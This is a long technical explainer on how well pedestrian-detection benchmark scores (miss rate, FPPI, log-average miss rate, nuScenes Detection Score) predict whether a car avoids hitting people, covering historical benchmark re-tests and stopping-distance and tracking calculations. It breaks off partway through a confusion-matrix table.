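# How well pedestrian-detection scores predict whether a vehicle avoids hitting people

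## What detection scores count, and what a vehicle must do to avoid a pedestrian

Pedestrian detection means finding people in the images or laser scans that a vehicle records as it drives. Two kinds of system depend on it. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB) brakes a human-driven car when it predicts that the car will hit someone. An automated driving system does all of the steering and braking itself. In both, the detector is one of the first in a series of programs. It outputs a box for each suspected person, along with a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1.

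Researchers compare detectors by checking these lists against boxes that human annotators have drawn on the same recordings, so the scores measure agreement with the annotators. On the road, the car must stop in time for a pedestrian and must not brake when nobody is in the way. Whether it does so also depends on a good deal of software between the detector and the brakes.

### From camera frame to brakes

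A car travelling at 55 km/h covers about 15 metres per second. *Pedestrian Detection*, the 2009 paper by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues that introduced the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, gives a rule of thumb for their vehicle-mounted camera: a person's distance in metres is about 1,800 divided by their height in pixels. If a woman 1.8 m tall steps off the kerb ahead of the car, she is 60 m and four seconds away when she is 30 pixels tall in the image, and 22.5 m and one and a half seconds away when she is 80 pixels tall. Most of the steps described below have to happen in the two and a half seconds between those points.

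To avoid a pedestrian, a vehicle must first detect them. Older detectors slide a small rectangular window across the image in fine steps and at many sizes, and a classifier labels each window as pedestrian or not. Newer ones pass the whole image through a neural network that outputs boxes directly. Both kinds tend to put several overlapping boxes on the same person. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the most confident box, deleting any that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the next most confident box that remains. When two people walk close together, NMS can delete the box for one of them.

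A tracker then links the woman's box in this frame to her box in the previous one, which gives her speed and direction. Prediction extends that movement a few seconds ahead. The planning software, or planner, compares her predicted path with the car's and sets the car's intended path and speed. A controller converts that plan into steering and braking.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a chain like this in the driving simulator CARLA, with a laser scanner in place of the camera. They discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.3 and estimated speed from how far a box's centre had moved between the last two time steps. The planner received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. At 20 scans a second, the rate of their training data, four frames take a fifth of a second,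 in which the car above travels 3 m.

Under that last setting, a detector could find the woman in three frames out of every four and always miss her in the fourth. It would have found her 75% of the time, but the planner would never receive any information about her unless the tracker bridged the gaps.

### Matches, misses and the confidence threshold

A benchmark needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as having found a person. For boxes on an image the usual rule is intersection over union (IoU):

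IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

and the usual requirement is an IoU above 0.5. Take a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, overlaps it by 3,000 square pixels out of a combined 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box matches. At 15 pixels too far left the IoU is 0.45 and it doesn't. Dollár and colleagues described the 50% limit as arbitrary but reasonable.

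Each labelled person can match only one box. On the EuroCity Persons benchmark, for example, TU Delft credits the most confident of several matching boxes and counts the others as errors. Three counts come out of this:

- A true positive (TP) is a predicted box that matches a labelled person.
- A false positive (FP) is a predicted box that matches nobody.
- A false negative (FN) is a labelled person whom no box matches.

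All three depend on the confidence threshold, the value below which the software throws boxes away. A lower threshold finds more people and lets in more false boxes. From the counts follow the basic ratios:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

false positives per image (FPPI) = FP / number of images

The table uses an invented test set that is small enough to check by hand. It has ten images and five labelled pedestrians, and the detector returns seven boxes after merging. Each row gives the ratios when the threshold is just low enough to keep that row's box and all the boxes above it.

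| Confidence of box | Matches a person? | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | FPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | no | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps four boxes, three correct and one false, and misses two of the five people. At 0.25, it finds a fourth person but also adds a second false box, and it misses the fifth person at every threshold.

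Detection scores also leave some people out. Benchmarks mark some labelled people as "ignore", so finding or missing them does not affect a detector's score. TU Delft does this for people who are behind glass, sitting or lying, so a detector is not penalised for missing someone lying in the road. Many comparisons use only the "reasonable" subset, which also excludes anyone under 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. The distance at which a person is 50 pixels tall varies between datasets. By the Caltech rule, it is 36 m. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses the sharper CityPersons images, where a person 22 m away is about 190 pixels tall, so the 50-pixel limit is at roughly 80 m.

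### Windows and images

The table counts false boxes per image. Many early papers instead reported false positives per window (FPPW), the share of pedestrian-free windows that the classifier wrongly labels as pedestrian:

FPPW = pedestrian-free windows labelled as pedestrian / all pedestrian-free windows tested

Testing a detector on individual image windows gives its error as a simple percentage, because the number of windows is known. A whole image has no natural count of the places where the detector correctly reported nobody. Testing on windows also isolates the classifier from merging and other post-processing.

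The trouble is the size of the number of windows. An FPPW of 1 in 10,000 sounds strict. Assume that the detector scans 50,000 windows per image (the true figure depends on the size of the image and on how finely the window steps across it). Almost all of them contain no pedestrian, so

50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 false detections per image

before merging. Over the ten images of the example that makes 50, where the table has a single false box at a threshold of 0.5. To get down to one without any help from merging, the classifier could afford only one mistake in 500,000 windows.

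Merging reduces the number of false detections, since several often fall on the same object, such as a lamp post. But it removes them at different rates for different detectors. Dollár and colleagues pointed this out in 2009, when their re-test showed that per-window results can fail to predict per-image results. The multiplication therefore gives only a rough idea of scale.

### Turning a whole curve into one number

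A row of the table describes one threshold. Leaderboards want one figure per detector, so they summarise all the rows. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. In the example each person found adds one fifth to recall, so the area is the precision at each of those steps, added up and divided by five:

AP = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 5 = 0.68

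A person the detector never finds counts as zero in the average precision score. Mean average precision (mAP) is that score averaged over several kinds of object, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

For driving, though, precision has the drawback that it depends on how many people are present. If the example detector, at a threshold of 0.5, still finds 60% of pedestrians and produces one false box on a street with fifty pedestrians instead of five, its precision rises from 0.75 to 0.97, although the car has the same number of false boxes to handle. Dollár and colleagues therefore preferred to plot miss rate against FPPI, reasoning that a car can tolerate only so many false positives per image, however crowded the street is. *SecMLOps* (2026), a paper on securing machine-learning systems, repeats that reason and describes the log-average miss rate as the most popular metric for pedestrian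 detection.

The log-average miss rate (LAMR) condenses that plot. It takes nine FPPI limits, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, reads off the miss rate that the detector reaches within each limit, and averages the nine on a logarithmic scale:

LAMR = exp[ (ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9 ]

where m₁ to m₉ are the nine miss rates. In the example the four strictest limits allow no false box at all, because one false box in ten images is already 0.1. The miss rate there is 0.60. At the next two limits it is 0.40, and at the three loosest it is 0.20. The LAMR comes to 0.38. Lower is better, unlike with AP.

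LAMR averages a detector's miss rate over nine thresholds, but a car runs its detector at only one. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, using network designs from 2019 and 2020, and found the threshold at which each missed the fewest clearly visible people close to the car. They then counted the "ghost" detections at that threshold, meaning false boxes unrelated to any real pedestrian. The number of ghosts was unrelated to the detector's LAMR. These are old designs tested on a single dataset, but for any detector, an average over nine thresholds can improve without any improvement at the one in use.

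### The nuScenes Detection Score

A box on a flat image gives little information about where a person stands on the road. Detectors for automated driving mostly output three-dimensional boxes, but IoU works badly for pedestrians in three dimensions. A standing person covers perhaps 60 cm of ground, so a predicted box that is off by 60 cm has zero overlap, the same as a box on the far side of the street.

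*nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, replaced overlap with the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground. It computes AP for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results over the four limits and ten classes of object. For the boxes that match within 2 m, it also measures five errors: position in metres, size (as one minus the IoU of the aligned boxes), heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and the share of wrong attributes, such as sitting for standing. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines them:

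NDS = (1/10) × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error)) ]

with the sum running over the five errors. Half the weight lies on mAP and each error gets a tenth.

If pedestrians are the only class, AP is again 0.68, and the errors are 0.4 m, 0.3, 0.9 radians, 1.2 m/s and 0.2, then NDS = (3.4 + 2.2) / 10 = 0.56. The speed error contributes nothing because it exceeds 1, and the others contribute 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8. Cutting the speed error to 0.2 m/s would add 0.08 to NDS, as much as raising AP from 0.68 to 0.84.

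That exchange rate may not suit a car approaching a crossing. An error of 1.2 m/s is close to walking pace, so it could make a walking pedestrian appear nearly stationary. The centre-distance rule also allows large position errors. A box 1.9 m to one side of the true position counts as a match at two of the four limits, but 1.9 m can separate a pedestrian on the pavement from one in front of the car.

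A score averaged over classes can hide large differences in how well detectors find pedestrians. In the original nuScenes tests, PointPillars, a laser-based detector, and MonoDIS, a camera-based one, had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. On pedestrians alone, their AP was 59.7% and 37.0%. Their NDS differed more than their mAP, at 45.3% and 38.4%, mainly because MonoDIS made larger errors in position and speed. Both detectors are long out of date, but *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses the same four distances and the same formula for scoring.

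### What the vehicle has to achieve

Driving outcomes are simpler to define. A collision is contact between the vehicle and the person. Impact speed is the vehicle's speed at contact, which distinguishes a car that braked from 50 to 15 km/h from one that never braked. A false activation is braking by the system when there is nothing to avoid, and developers can count these per kilometre or per thousand kilometres driven. Collision counts need to be paired with a measure of this kind, because a car that never moves has no collisions. CARLA's Driving Score, which Schreier and colleagues used alongside a collision count, combines the share of the route completed with a factor for collisions and traffic violations.

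Detection scores do not convert directly into these units. With a camera that records ten frames a second, the example detector at 0.1 FPPI produces one false box every second, or 3,600 an hour. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 72 per kilometre. A car that braked for each of them would be undrivable. In practice the tracker drops boxes that appear in a single frame, and the planner does not need to brake for a false pedestrian on a balcony. A roadside poster of a person at a bend may get past both, because the detector can report it in frame after frame. FPPI counts one poster detected in 3,600 frames the same as 3,600 scattered errors.

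Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, makes the same point about individual matches. A true positive can be dangerous if its estimated speed is wrong, and a false positive or false negative can be harmless if it is far enough away. In one of his examples, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. If the short box doesn't match the long true one, the benchmark records both a false positive and a false negative, although the driver behind needed only the rear end to be detected.

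Detection scores can also ignore delay. Hoss notes that a test may timestamp each detection with the moment the sensor recorded the data. A detector that takes half a second to compute then scores the same as an instant one, although a car at 55 km/h travels more than 7 m in that time. The nuScenes benchmark does measure some durations, including the time from an object's first appearance to its first detection, but only in its separate tracking task, and they do not count toward NDS.

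### Why developers use proxies anyway

A proxy metric is a quantity that people use because it is easy to measure and they expect it to track the outcome they care about. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute a detector's offline scores, which use logged data alone. Driving one detector through their simulated benchmark, 36 routes of about 1.5 km each, took three days on one graphics card, roughly a thousand times as long. For all 16 detectors in their study, that means about an hour of computing for the offline scores and 48 days for the simulation.

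That test runs in simulation, where a collision hurts no one. On a real road it would need a vehicle, many kilometres of driving and a way to keep people safe, and no two runs would present the same scene. Recordings let every laboratory score its detector on identical data as often as it likes, which is almost the only practical way for a team to work when it changes its network every day.

The case for detection scores rests on a testable assumption about the rest of the system. For a better score to mean fewer people hit, some of the additional people the detector finds must be in the car's path. The detector must find them early enough for braking to help, and steadily enough for the tracker to pass them on to the planner. The planner must then brake for them without also braking for a poster of a person.

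## Benchmark re-tests: from image windows to whole images

A detection score can predict what a car will do only if it predicts what the detector will output for a whole camera image. From 2005, the standard test for pedestrian detectors instead scored them on small windows cut out of photographs. A 2009 re-test on the whole photographs ranked the same detectors differently.

### The window test

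*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced a detector that other researchers soon tried to outperform. The detector, known as HOG, divides a window into small cells, measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction, and passes the measurements to a classifier. It separated people from background almost perfectly on the older MIT pedestrian photographs, so Dalal and Triggs released a harder dataset with more than 1,800 images of people. The dataset is named after INRIA, the French computer science institute that maintains it.

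The test that came with it uses cropped images. Each test person is centred in a window of 64 by 128 pixels and scaled to stand 96 pixels tall. The pedestrian-free windows are sampled at a fixed density from other photographs. The classifier labels every window, and the result is a curve of miss rate against false positives per window (FPPW), the share of pedestrian-free windows that it labels as containing a person.

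Most people in the field assumed that a detector that scored better on image windows would also do better on whole images. Dollár and colleagues chose seven promising detectors for their 2009 benchmark. The developers of five had published only window results.

### The same people in whole photographs

For the re-test, Dollár and colleagues used the 288 INRIA test photographs that contain people. These show the same pedestrians as the window test, but with their surroundings included. Each detector scanned the whole photograph and merged its own boxes, and the researchers scored only the final list. They did not retrain any of the detectors. Most detectors came directly from their developers, but Dollár's co-authors Wojek and Schiele had rebuilt VJ and Shapelet a year earlier.

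Five detectors had results on both tests. The table shows how Dollár and colleagues ranked them on the originally published window results in their 2012 extension of the study. It also gives each detector's 2009 miss rate on whole photographs at an average of one false box per image (1 FPPI).

| Detector | What it measures | Order on windows | Miss rate on whole images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HikSvm | edge directions, with a more complex classifier than HOG | 1 | 0.26 |
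| Shapelet | short edge shapes learned from examples | 2 | 0.50 (original code: 0.85) |
| HOG | edge directions | 3 | 0.21 |
| FtrMine | light and dark patterns from a very large pool | 4 | 0.31 |
| VJ | simple light and dark patterns | 5 | 0.42 |

HOG rose from third to first, and Shapelet fell from second to last. Two detectors without window results did better than all five. MultiFtr, which combines several kinds of measurement, missed 15% of people, and LatSvm, which looks for body parts, missed 19%.

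The Shapelet version that missed 50% of people was a complete rebuild as well as a correction, so other changes may explain part of the drop from 85%. Dollár and colleagues lacked the time and memory to run HikSvm on enlarged images, so it could not find small people. That should matter little on INRIA, where nine in ten test people are at least 139 pixels tall.

The 2012 extension repeated the comparison with ten detectors and used the log-average miss rate for whole images. Dollár and colleagues called the window and whole-image scores only weakly correlated. The detectors' rankings on the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A developer choosing by window results would have picked HogLbp, which had a log-average miss rate of 39% on whole images. ChnFtrs ranked fifth on windows but had a rate of 22% on whole images.

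One detector, PoseInv, accounts for much of the disagreement. It ranked third on windows and ninth on whole images, but Dollár and colleagues had run a variant with a different type of classifier, so the two results are not for quite the same detector. Without PoseInv, the correlation rises to 0.85, and the five weakest of the remaining nine detectors rank in the same order on both tests. Only the best four change places, but a developer would be choosing among those four.

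### What cropped windows leave out

A cropped test window holds either a whole person, centred and at the right size, or no part of a person. A detector that scans a photograph also examines windows that contain only part of a person, such as a head, a pair of legs, or half a body next to a wall.

Suppose a person is 200 pixels tall and 80 wide, and the classifier accepts a window around the torso that is half as tall and half as wide. The window lies inside the true box and covers a quarter of it, so the IoU is 0.25. This is below the limit of 0.5, so the benchmark counts a false positive, and also a miss if no other box fits the person. A window centred on the person but twice as tall and twice as wide as the true box gives the same result. The window test contains no windows of this kind, so accepting them doesn't affect a classifier's score on that test.

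The scan itself adds errors because it tests window sizes in steps. In the 2009 study, HOG enlarged its window by 5% from one size to the next and HikSvm by 20%. With 5% steps, the closest window is always within about 2.5% of a person's true size, but with 20% steps it can be almost 10% off, and a classifier trained on windows that fit people exactly may reject it. Finer steps lower that risk but require more windows, which creates more chances of a false positive.

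Merging then works with the boxes the scan produced. If a badly placed box has the highest confidence, merging can delete the good one beside it, and the remaining box may fall below the limit.

Dollár and colleagues offered these as possible explanations and did not measure how much each contributed.

### Classifiers that learned the border

HikSvm and Shapelet had a different problem, caused by their training pictures. The windows with people and the windows without came from different procedures, and each procedure can leave its own traces along the edge of the window. If cropping left a faint blur around the edge of every picture of a person, a classifier could tell the two sets apart by the blur alone. It would do well on test crops with the same blur but badly on a photograph, where people have no such blur around them.

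Dollár and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting in both HikSvm and Shapelet, and it became apparent only after tests on whole images. The developers of both detectors acknowledged it. In the 2012 comparison, the flawed version of HikSvm had the best of the twelve window curves, and the flawed version of Shapelet had the third best. After correction, HikSvm ranked eighth and Shapelet last.

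After the correction, the five detectors in the table above rank on windows as HikSvm, HOG, FtrMine, VJ and Shapelet. Their order on whole images at 1 FPPI is the same, except that HikSvm and HOG swap places. The borders therefore seem to explain more of the largest reversals of 2009 than body parts, scan steps or merging do. A window test with clean crops could still have distinguished a poor detector from a decent one, but nobody knew the crops were flawed until someone ran the detectors on whole images.

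### An independent comparison

A year earlier, Hussein, Porikli and Davis (2008), in *Towards Practical Evaluation of Pedestrian Detectors*, had compared two detectors' results on crops with their results on whole images. One detector was a faster version of HOG that rejects easy windows early. The other describes each image patch by how measurements such as edge strength and position vary together (their covariance). They tested both detectors on INRIA and on near-infrared video filmed from a vehicle in an Asian city.

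On whole images, the researchers saw up to ten times as many false alarms as on crops, and a 25% higher miss rate. They suspected that some of the false alarms were real people in the background whom the annotators had not labelled. The covariance detector did better than the other detector on crops, and nearly always did on whole images too.

Their counting rules may be one reason. They still counted false alarms per scanned window, without merging, and treated a window as pedestrian-free only if its IoU with every labelled person was below 1/16. The torso box in the example above, with an IoU of 0.25, would count as neither a hit nor a false alarm. Their test therefore left out merging and most errors on body parts, both of which Dollár and colleagues later gave as reasons for the changed ranking.

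In a fuller journal version of the study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework and a Comparative Study for Human Detectors* (2009), Hussein and colleagues trained and tested each detector on ten different divisions of the data to see which differences were larger than chance. On INRIA, moving to whole images roughly doubled the miss rate of both detectors, an increase of about 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. When the researchers shrank the pictures and used windows of 24 by 48 pixels, the scan moved by only one or two pixels at a time and the increase was no longer significant. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from people whose positions fall between steps of the scan, at least in a test without merging.

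They also found that the ranking of the HOG and covariance detectors depended on how each was programmed to search for people of different sizes. A detector can resize the photograph and keep its window fixed, or it can resize the patterns it looks for. Resizing the patterns is faster, and for HOG on INRIA it cut processing time by about 40% with no significant loss in performance. For the covariance detector, it raised the miss rate so much that HOG moved ahead. A test on crops cannot distinguish the two versions of the covariance detector, because every crop is already the right size.

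### From holiday photographs to street video

Even with whole-image scoring, the INRIA photographs remained unlike road scenes. Most are holiday pictures, and the median person in the test set is 279 pixels tall. In the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, about ten hours of video from a car in Los Angeles traffic, the median is 48 pixels. On that video, HOG missed 84% of people at one false positive per image, four times its miss rate on INRIA. MultiFtr, the best of the seven detectors, missed 82%.

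Dollár and colleagues broke the results down by height and by how much of the person was hidden. All the figures are miss rates at 1 FPPI.

| Pedestrians counted | HOG | MultiFtr |
|---|---|---|
| fully visible, 80 pixels or taller | 39% | 52% |
| fully visible, 30 to 80 pixels | 73% | 72% |
| fully visible, 30 pixels or less | 94% | 92% |
| 50 pixels or taller, fully visible | 47% | 55% |
| 50 pixels or taller, up to 35% hidden | 74% | 71% |
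| 50 pixels or taller, 35% to 80% hidden | 93% | 94% |

HOG was clearly better on large, visible people, but MultiFtr was slightly better overall because such people are a minority in the video. About 68% of the labelled boxes are between 30 and 80 pixels tall, the heights at which a safety system has to detect people. More than 70% of pedestrians are partly or fully hidden in at least one frame.

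These detectors had mostly been trained on INRIA, and Dollár and colleagues expected some improvement from retraining on street video. They later found that their 2009 software had made the results by height look worse than they were. Before scoring a height band, the software deleted every box whose height fell outside it. A person 82 pixels tall with a well-placed box of 78 pixels therefore counted as a miss in the top band, which covered people over 80 pixels. The 2012 extension used a wider margin, but the difference in detection between near and distant people remained. At one false box per ten images, the best of sixteen detectors missed 20 to 30% of people over 80 pixels tall and around 80% of those between 30 and 80.

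### Whole-image benchmarks today

Detectors did so badly on small and hidden people in those 2012 results that Dollár and colleagues moved their main comparison to a "reasonable" subset of people who are easy to see. The median person in their video is 48 pixels tall, just under the subset's 50-pixel minimum. According to Feifel and colleagues, the log-average miss rate on the reasonable part of CityPersons was still the most common measure in 2025, and *SecMLOps* used the same setting in 2026.

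Neural networks have since greatly lowered the scores. The table compares the best detector from the 2012 study with the leading entries on two newer datasets.

| Benchmark and detector | Log-average miss rate, reasonable | Log-average miss rate, hidden people |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech, MultiFtr+Motion (2010) | 51% | 93% |
| CityPersons, APD (2020) | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| EuroCity Persons, SPNet (2020) | 4.2% | 21.6% |

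The cameras, cities and definitions of "hidden" differ, so the rows do not measure progress exactly, but they are enough to show that the 2009 figures are out of date. On both newer datasets, though, the miss rate for hidden people is still about five times the rate for the reasonable subset, and the detector with the better score on the reasonable subset is not always better at detecting hidden people. In the comparison by Feifel and colleagues, CSP has a slightly higher miss rate than PRNet on the reasonable subset (11.0% against 10.8%) but a lower one for heavily hidden people (49.3% against 53.3%).

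The leading scores are also getting old. On TU Delft's main leaderboard for EuroCity Persons, the best entry dates from March 2020. The newest, from January 2024, scored 12.1% on the "reasonable" subset. Feifel and colleagues' state-of-the-art table, published in November 2025, lists designs from 2018 to 2021. Teams can build better detectors without submitting them, so these lists are a weak guide to the detectors in today's cars.

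Most leaderboards don't limit computing time, a serious omission in the early studies. MultiFtr+Motion, the most accurate detector of 2012, took four to five minutes to search each image for people down to 50 pixels. *Monocular Pedestrian Detection* (Enzweiler and Gavrila, 2009) found that the best choice of detector depended on the time available. HOG worked best at high resolution and low speed. Close to real time, the best detector was from the same family as VJ, although VJ had the worst overall result on the Caltech video. Fast detection is easier to achieve now, but small networks still sacrifice accuracy for speed. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) describes a detector that takes 30 milliseconds per image and has a log-average miss rate of 69% on CityPersons.

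An average over all pedestrians can also hide a detector's failure on one group of them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) counts 589 labelled people in the reasonable part of the INRIA test set, 7% of them children. A detector could miss every child, about 41 in all, and its miss rate would rise by at most seven percentage points. The paper calls miss rate "an intuitive indicator of safety risk", on the grounds that missing a pedestrian can lead directly to a collision. It applies this proxy assumption to a set made up mostly of holiday photographs.

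*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) computes separate miss rates by pose and by occlusion, at fixed confidence thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Using fixed thresholds is closer to how a car runs its detector, but it makes detectors harder to compare, because two detectors at a threshold of 0.5 may produce very different numbers of false boxes.

Whole-image scoring also treats every frame as a separate test. A miss rate of 40% may mean that the detector never finds four people in ten, or that it finds each person in six frames out of ten. Enzweiler and Gavrila found that combining detections over time improved every detector they tested, and Dollár and colleagues regarded single-frame results as a lower bound on what a full system can do. The Caltech results from Dollár's team cannot be used to tell which kind of miss occurred. To save computing time, the team scored only every thirtieth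 frame, or one per second of video, and the average pedestrian is in view for five seconds.

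## Mathematical models: from missed frames to a failed stop

Whether a missed frame matters depends on how many more chances the detector will get to spot the pedestrian before the car has to brake. Simple mechanics gives a rough count of those chances. Probability then shows how differently two detectors with the same miss rate can perform on the road.

### The last useful frame

A car that has to stop covers ground in two stages. During the delay t between the camera recording a person and the brakes taking hold, it continues at its full speed v. It then slows at a deceleration a. Braking to a standstill takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which uses up v²/(2a) metres. Together:

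stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

If a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and starts braking after a half-second delay, it travels 7.5 m during the delay. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels another 16.1 m while braking, so it needs 23.6 m to stop.

By the rule of thumb from Dollár and colleagues, a person 80 pixels tall is 22.5 m away. If the detector first finds them there, the car has 15 m left when the brakes take hold and hits them at √(15² − 2 × 7 × 15), or about 4 m/s (14 km/h). A person 30 pixels tall is 60 m away, so a car that detects them at that size can easily stop in time. The car needs 23.6 m to stop, so it can drive another 36.4 m before detecting the person and still avoid the collision. If the camera records ten frames a second, the car moves 1.5 m per frame, which gives the detector about 24 frames to find the person in time.

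Impact speed rises steeply after the last of those frames. It equals √(2a × shortfall), where the shortfall is how far past the person the car would stop. The car hits the person at 16 km/h if it is one frame too late, 23 km/h if it is two frames late, and 33 km/h if it is four.

The number of useful frames depends heavily on speed. The table keeps the same delay and deceleration and starts counting at 30 pixels.

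| Speed | Stopping distance | Person's height in pixels at that distance | Useful frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12.1 m | 148 | 47 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 23.6 m | 76 | 24 |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 38.6 m | 47 | 10 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 57.1 m | 32 | 1 |

At 72 km/h, a person is 47 pixels tall in the last frame that leaves the car enough distance to brake. The "reasonable" subset of the Caltech benchmark starts at 50 pixels, so every person it counts would already be too close for this car to avoid by braking. With a sharper camera, a person would be 50 pixels tall at a greater distance, but a miss rate is informative only for distances at which the car can still act on a detection.

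Some developers have set their detection targets by distance. For a stereo-camera project, the U.S. Department of Transportation asked for a system that would detect 98% of the pedestrians in the car's path, counted in every frame, at a range of 40 m by day and 25 m by night. For the car at 15 m/s, that leaves ten frames before the last useful point by day and less than one at night.

### One miss rate, two outcomes

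Two hypothetical detectors each miss 20% of labelled pedestrians and produce the same number of false boxes. The first misses at random, so it has an 80% chance of detecting each pedestrian in each frame, regardless of what happened in earlier frames. The second detects the same four out of five pedestrians in every frame and never detects the fifth.

The random detector misses a person in all 24 frames with a probability of 0.2²⁴, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so in practice this never happens. The other detector misses one person in five for all 24 frames.

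That comparison assumes that a single detection is enough to make the car brake. Suppose instead that the tracker needs four consecutive detections, as in the simulated car of Schreier and colleagues, and that the half-second delay starts after the fourth. Let p be the chance of a detection in one frame and F(n) the chance that n frames contain no run of four. F(n) is 1 for fewer than four frames and 1 − p⁴ for exactly four. After that,

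F(n) = F(n−1) − (1 − p) × p⁴ × F(n−5)

because the first run can end at frame n only if four detections follow a miss and the n−5 frames before that miss contain no run. The table gives the chance that the car gets no confirmed pedestrian within 24 frames.

| Frames missed | Random misses, one detection enough | Random misses, four in a row needed | Same people missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
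| 10% | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.013% | 10% |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.76% | 20% |
| 40% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21% | 40% |

Halving the miss rate from 20% to 10% cuts the number of lost pedestrians almost 60-fold if misses are random and the tracker is strict, but only halves it if misses are persistent. A tracker that bridges short gaps would bring the third column closer to the second, but no tracker can track a person the detector never finds.

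Real detectors lie somewhere between the two, and even a small share of persistent misses can cause almost all the failures. If a detector always misses 1% of people and misses the others at random in 19.2% of frames, its overall miss rate is still 20%. A car that needs only one detection then fails to detect about one person in a hundred, almost always someone in the persistent 1%.

A detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused the miss is usually still present. In the Caltech video, Dollár and colleagues found that 19% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden in every frame in which they appeared. People who appear small in the image are also harder to detect, and a distant person stays small for many frames.

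Benchmarks provide little data on how long misses last. As Hoss notes, the nuScenes tracking task scores only two frames per second, so the 2.4 seconds available to the car at 15 m/s contain about five scored frames. *TRIM* (2026) tests whether a monitor flags missed objects better when it uses a detector's internal activity over several frames instead of a single frame. The paper labels a frame as an error if the detector misses any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. Several error frames in a row therefore don't show how long the detector missed any one person, because it may have missed a different road user in each frame.

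### Millions of decisions an hour

False alarms multiply in the same way. *Pedestrian Detection for Driving Assistance Systems* (Shashua, Gdalyahu and Hayun, 2004) described a prototype camera system from the company Mobileye and compared its single-frame results with those of the complete system.

The prototype processed ten frames a second. A filter discarded most of each image and passed an average of 75 windows per frame to a classifier, which therefore made 2.7 million decisions an hour. At the chosen threshold, the classifier found 93.5% of pedestrians and wrongly accepted 8% of pedestrian-free windows. If nearly all windows are pedestrian-free, it would make more than 200,000 false detections an hour.

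Shashua and colleagues wanted fewer than one false alarm in three hours for people in the car's path or moving towards it. That allows one mistake in 8.1 million decisions, a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. (The paper prints 10⁻⁸, which doesn't follow from its figures.) The classifier's rate was about 650,000 times too high, and they did not expect a better classifier to close that gap.

They relied on later stages instead. Candidates that passed the classifier went through an approval process over several frames, which checked for a walking rhythm, movement towards the car's path, steady classifier scores and good tracking. It also used detectors for vehicles, poles and guard rails to rule out lookalikes. The researchers collected results from five hours of daytime driving, mostly in central Tokyo and Jerusalem. The two rows for standing pedestrians come from a single hour in Tokyo.

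| Pedestrians | Detected | False alarms | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving towards the car's path | 96% | 1 | over 95%, under 1 per 3 hours |
| standing in the path | 93% | 3 in one hour | over 95%, under 1 per 3 hours |
| standing outside the path | 85% | 102 in one hour | 95%, 360 per hour |

The complete system therefore raised a few false alarms in the path, whereas the classifier alone would have raised hundreds of thousands. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the 8%. However, the numbers are small, and the company tested its own product in good weather.

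Approval also took time. For people moving towards the car's path, the average delay was 4.6 frames within 15 m, 11.2 frames between 15 and 25 m, and 21.7 frames between 25 and 30 m. In 21.7 frames, a car at 15 m/s would cover 33 m and pass the person before the system had approved them. At 30 km/h it would cover 18 m, leaving 7 to 12 m to stop. It needs about 9 m with the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier. A stricter approval process reduces false alarms but leaves the car less time to brake.

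### A car as a Markov chain

A car adjusts its speed continually as new detections arrive, but the calculations so far treat braking as a single event. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) models this cycle of detection and speed adjustment and computes the probability that the car stops if there is a pedestrian and not otherwise.

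Their starting point is a confusion matrix, which lists how often a detector gives each answer for each true situation. This is one of the illustrative matrices from the paper:

| Detector's answer | Pedestrian is there | Other object is there | Nothing is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
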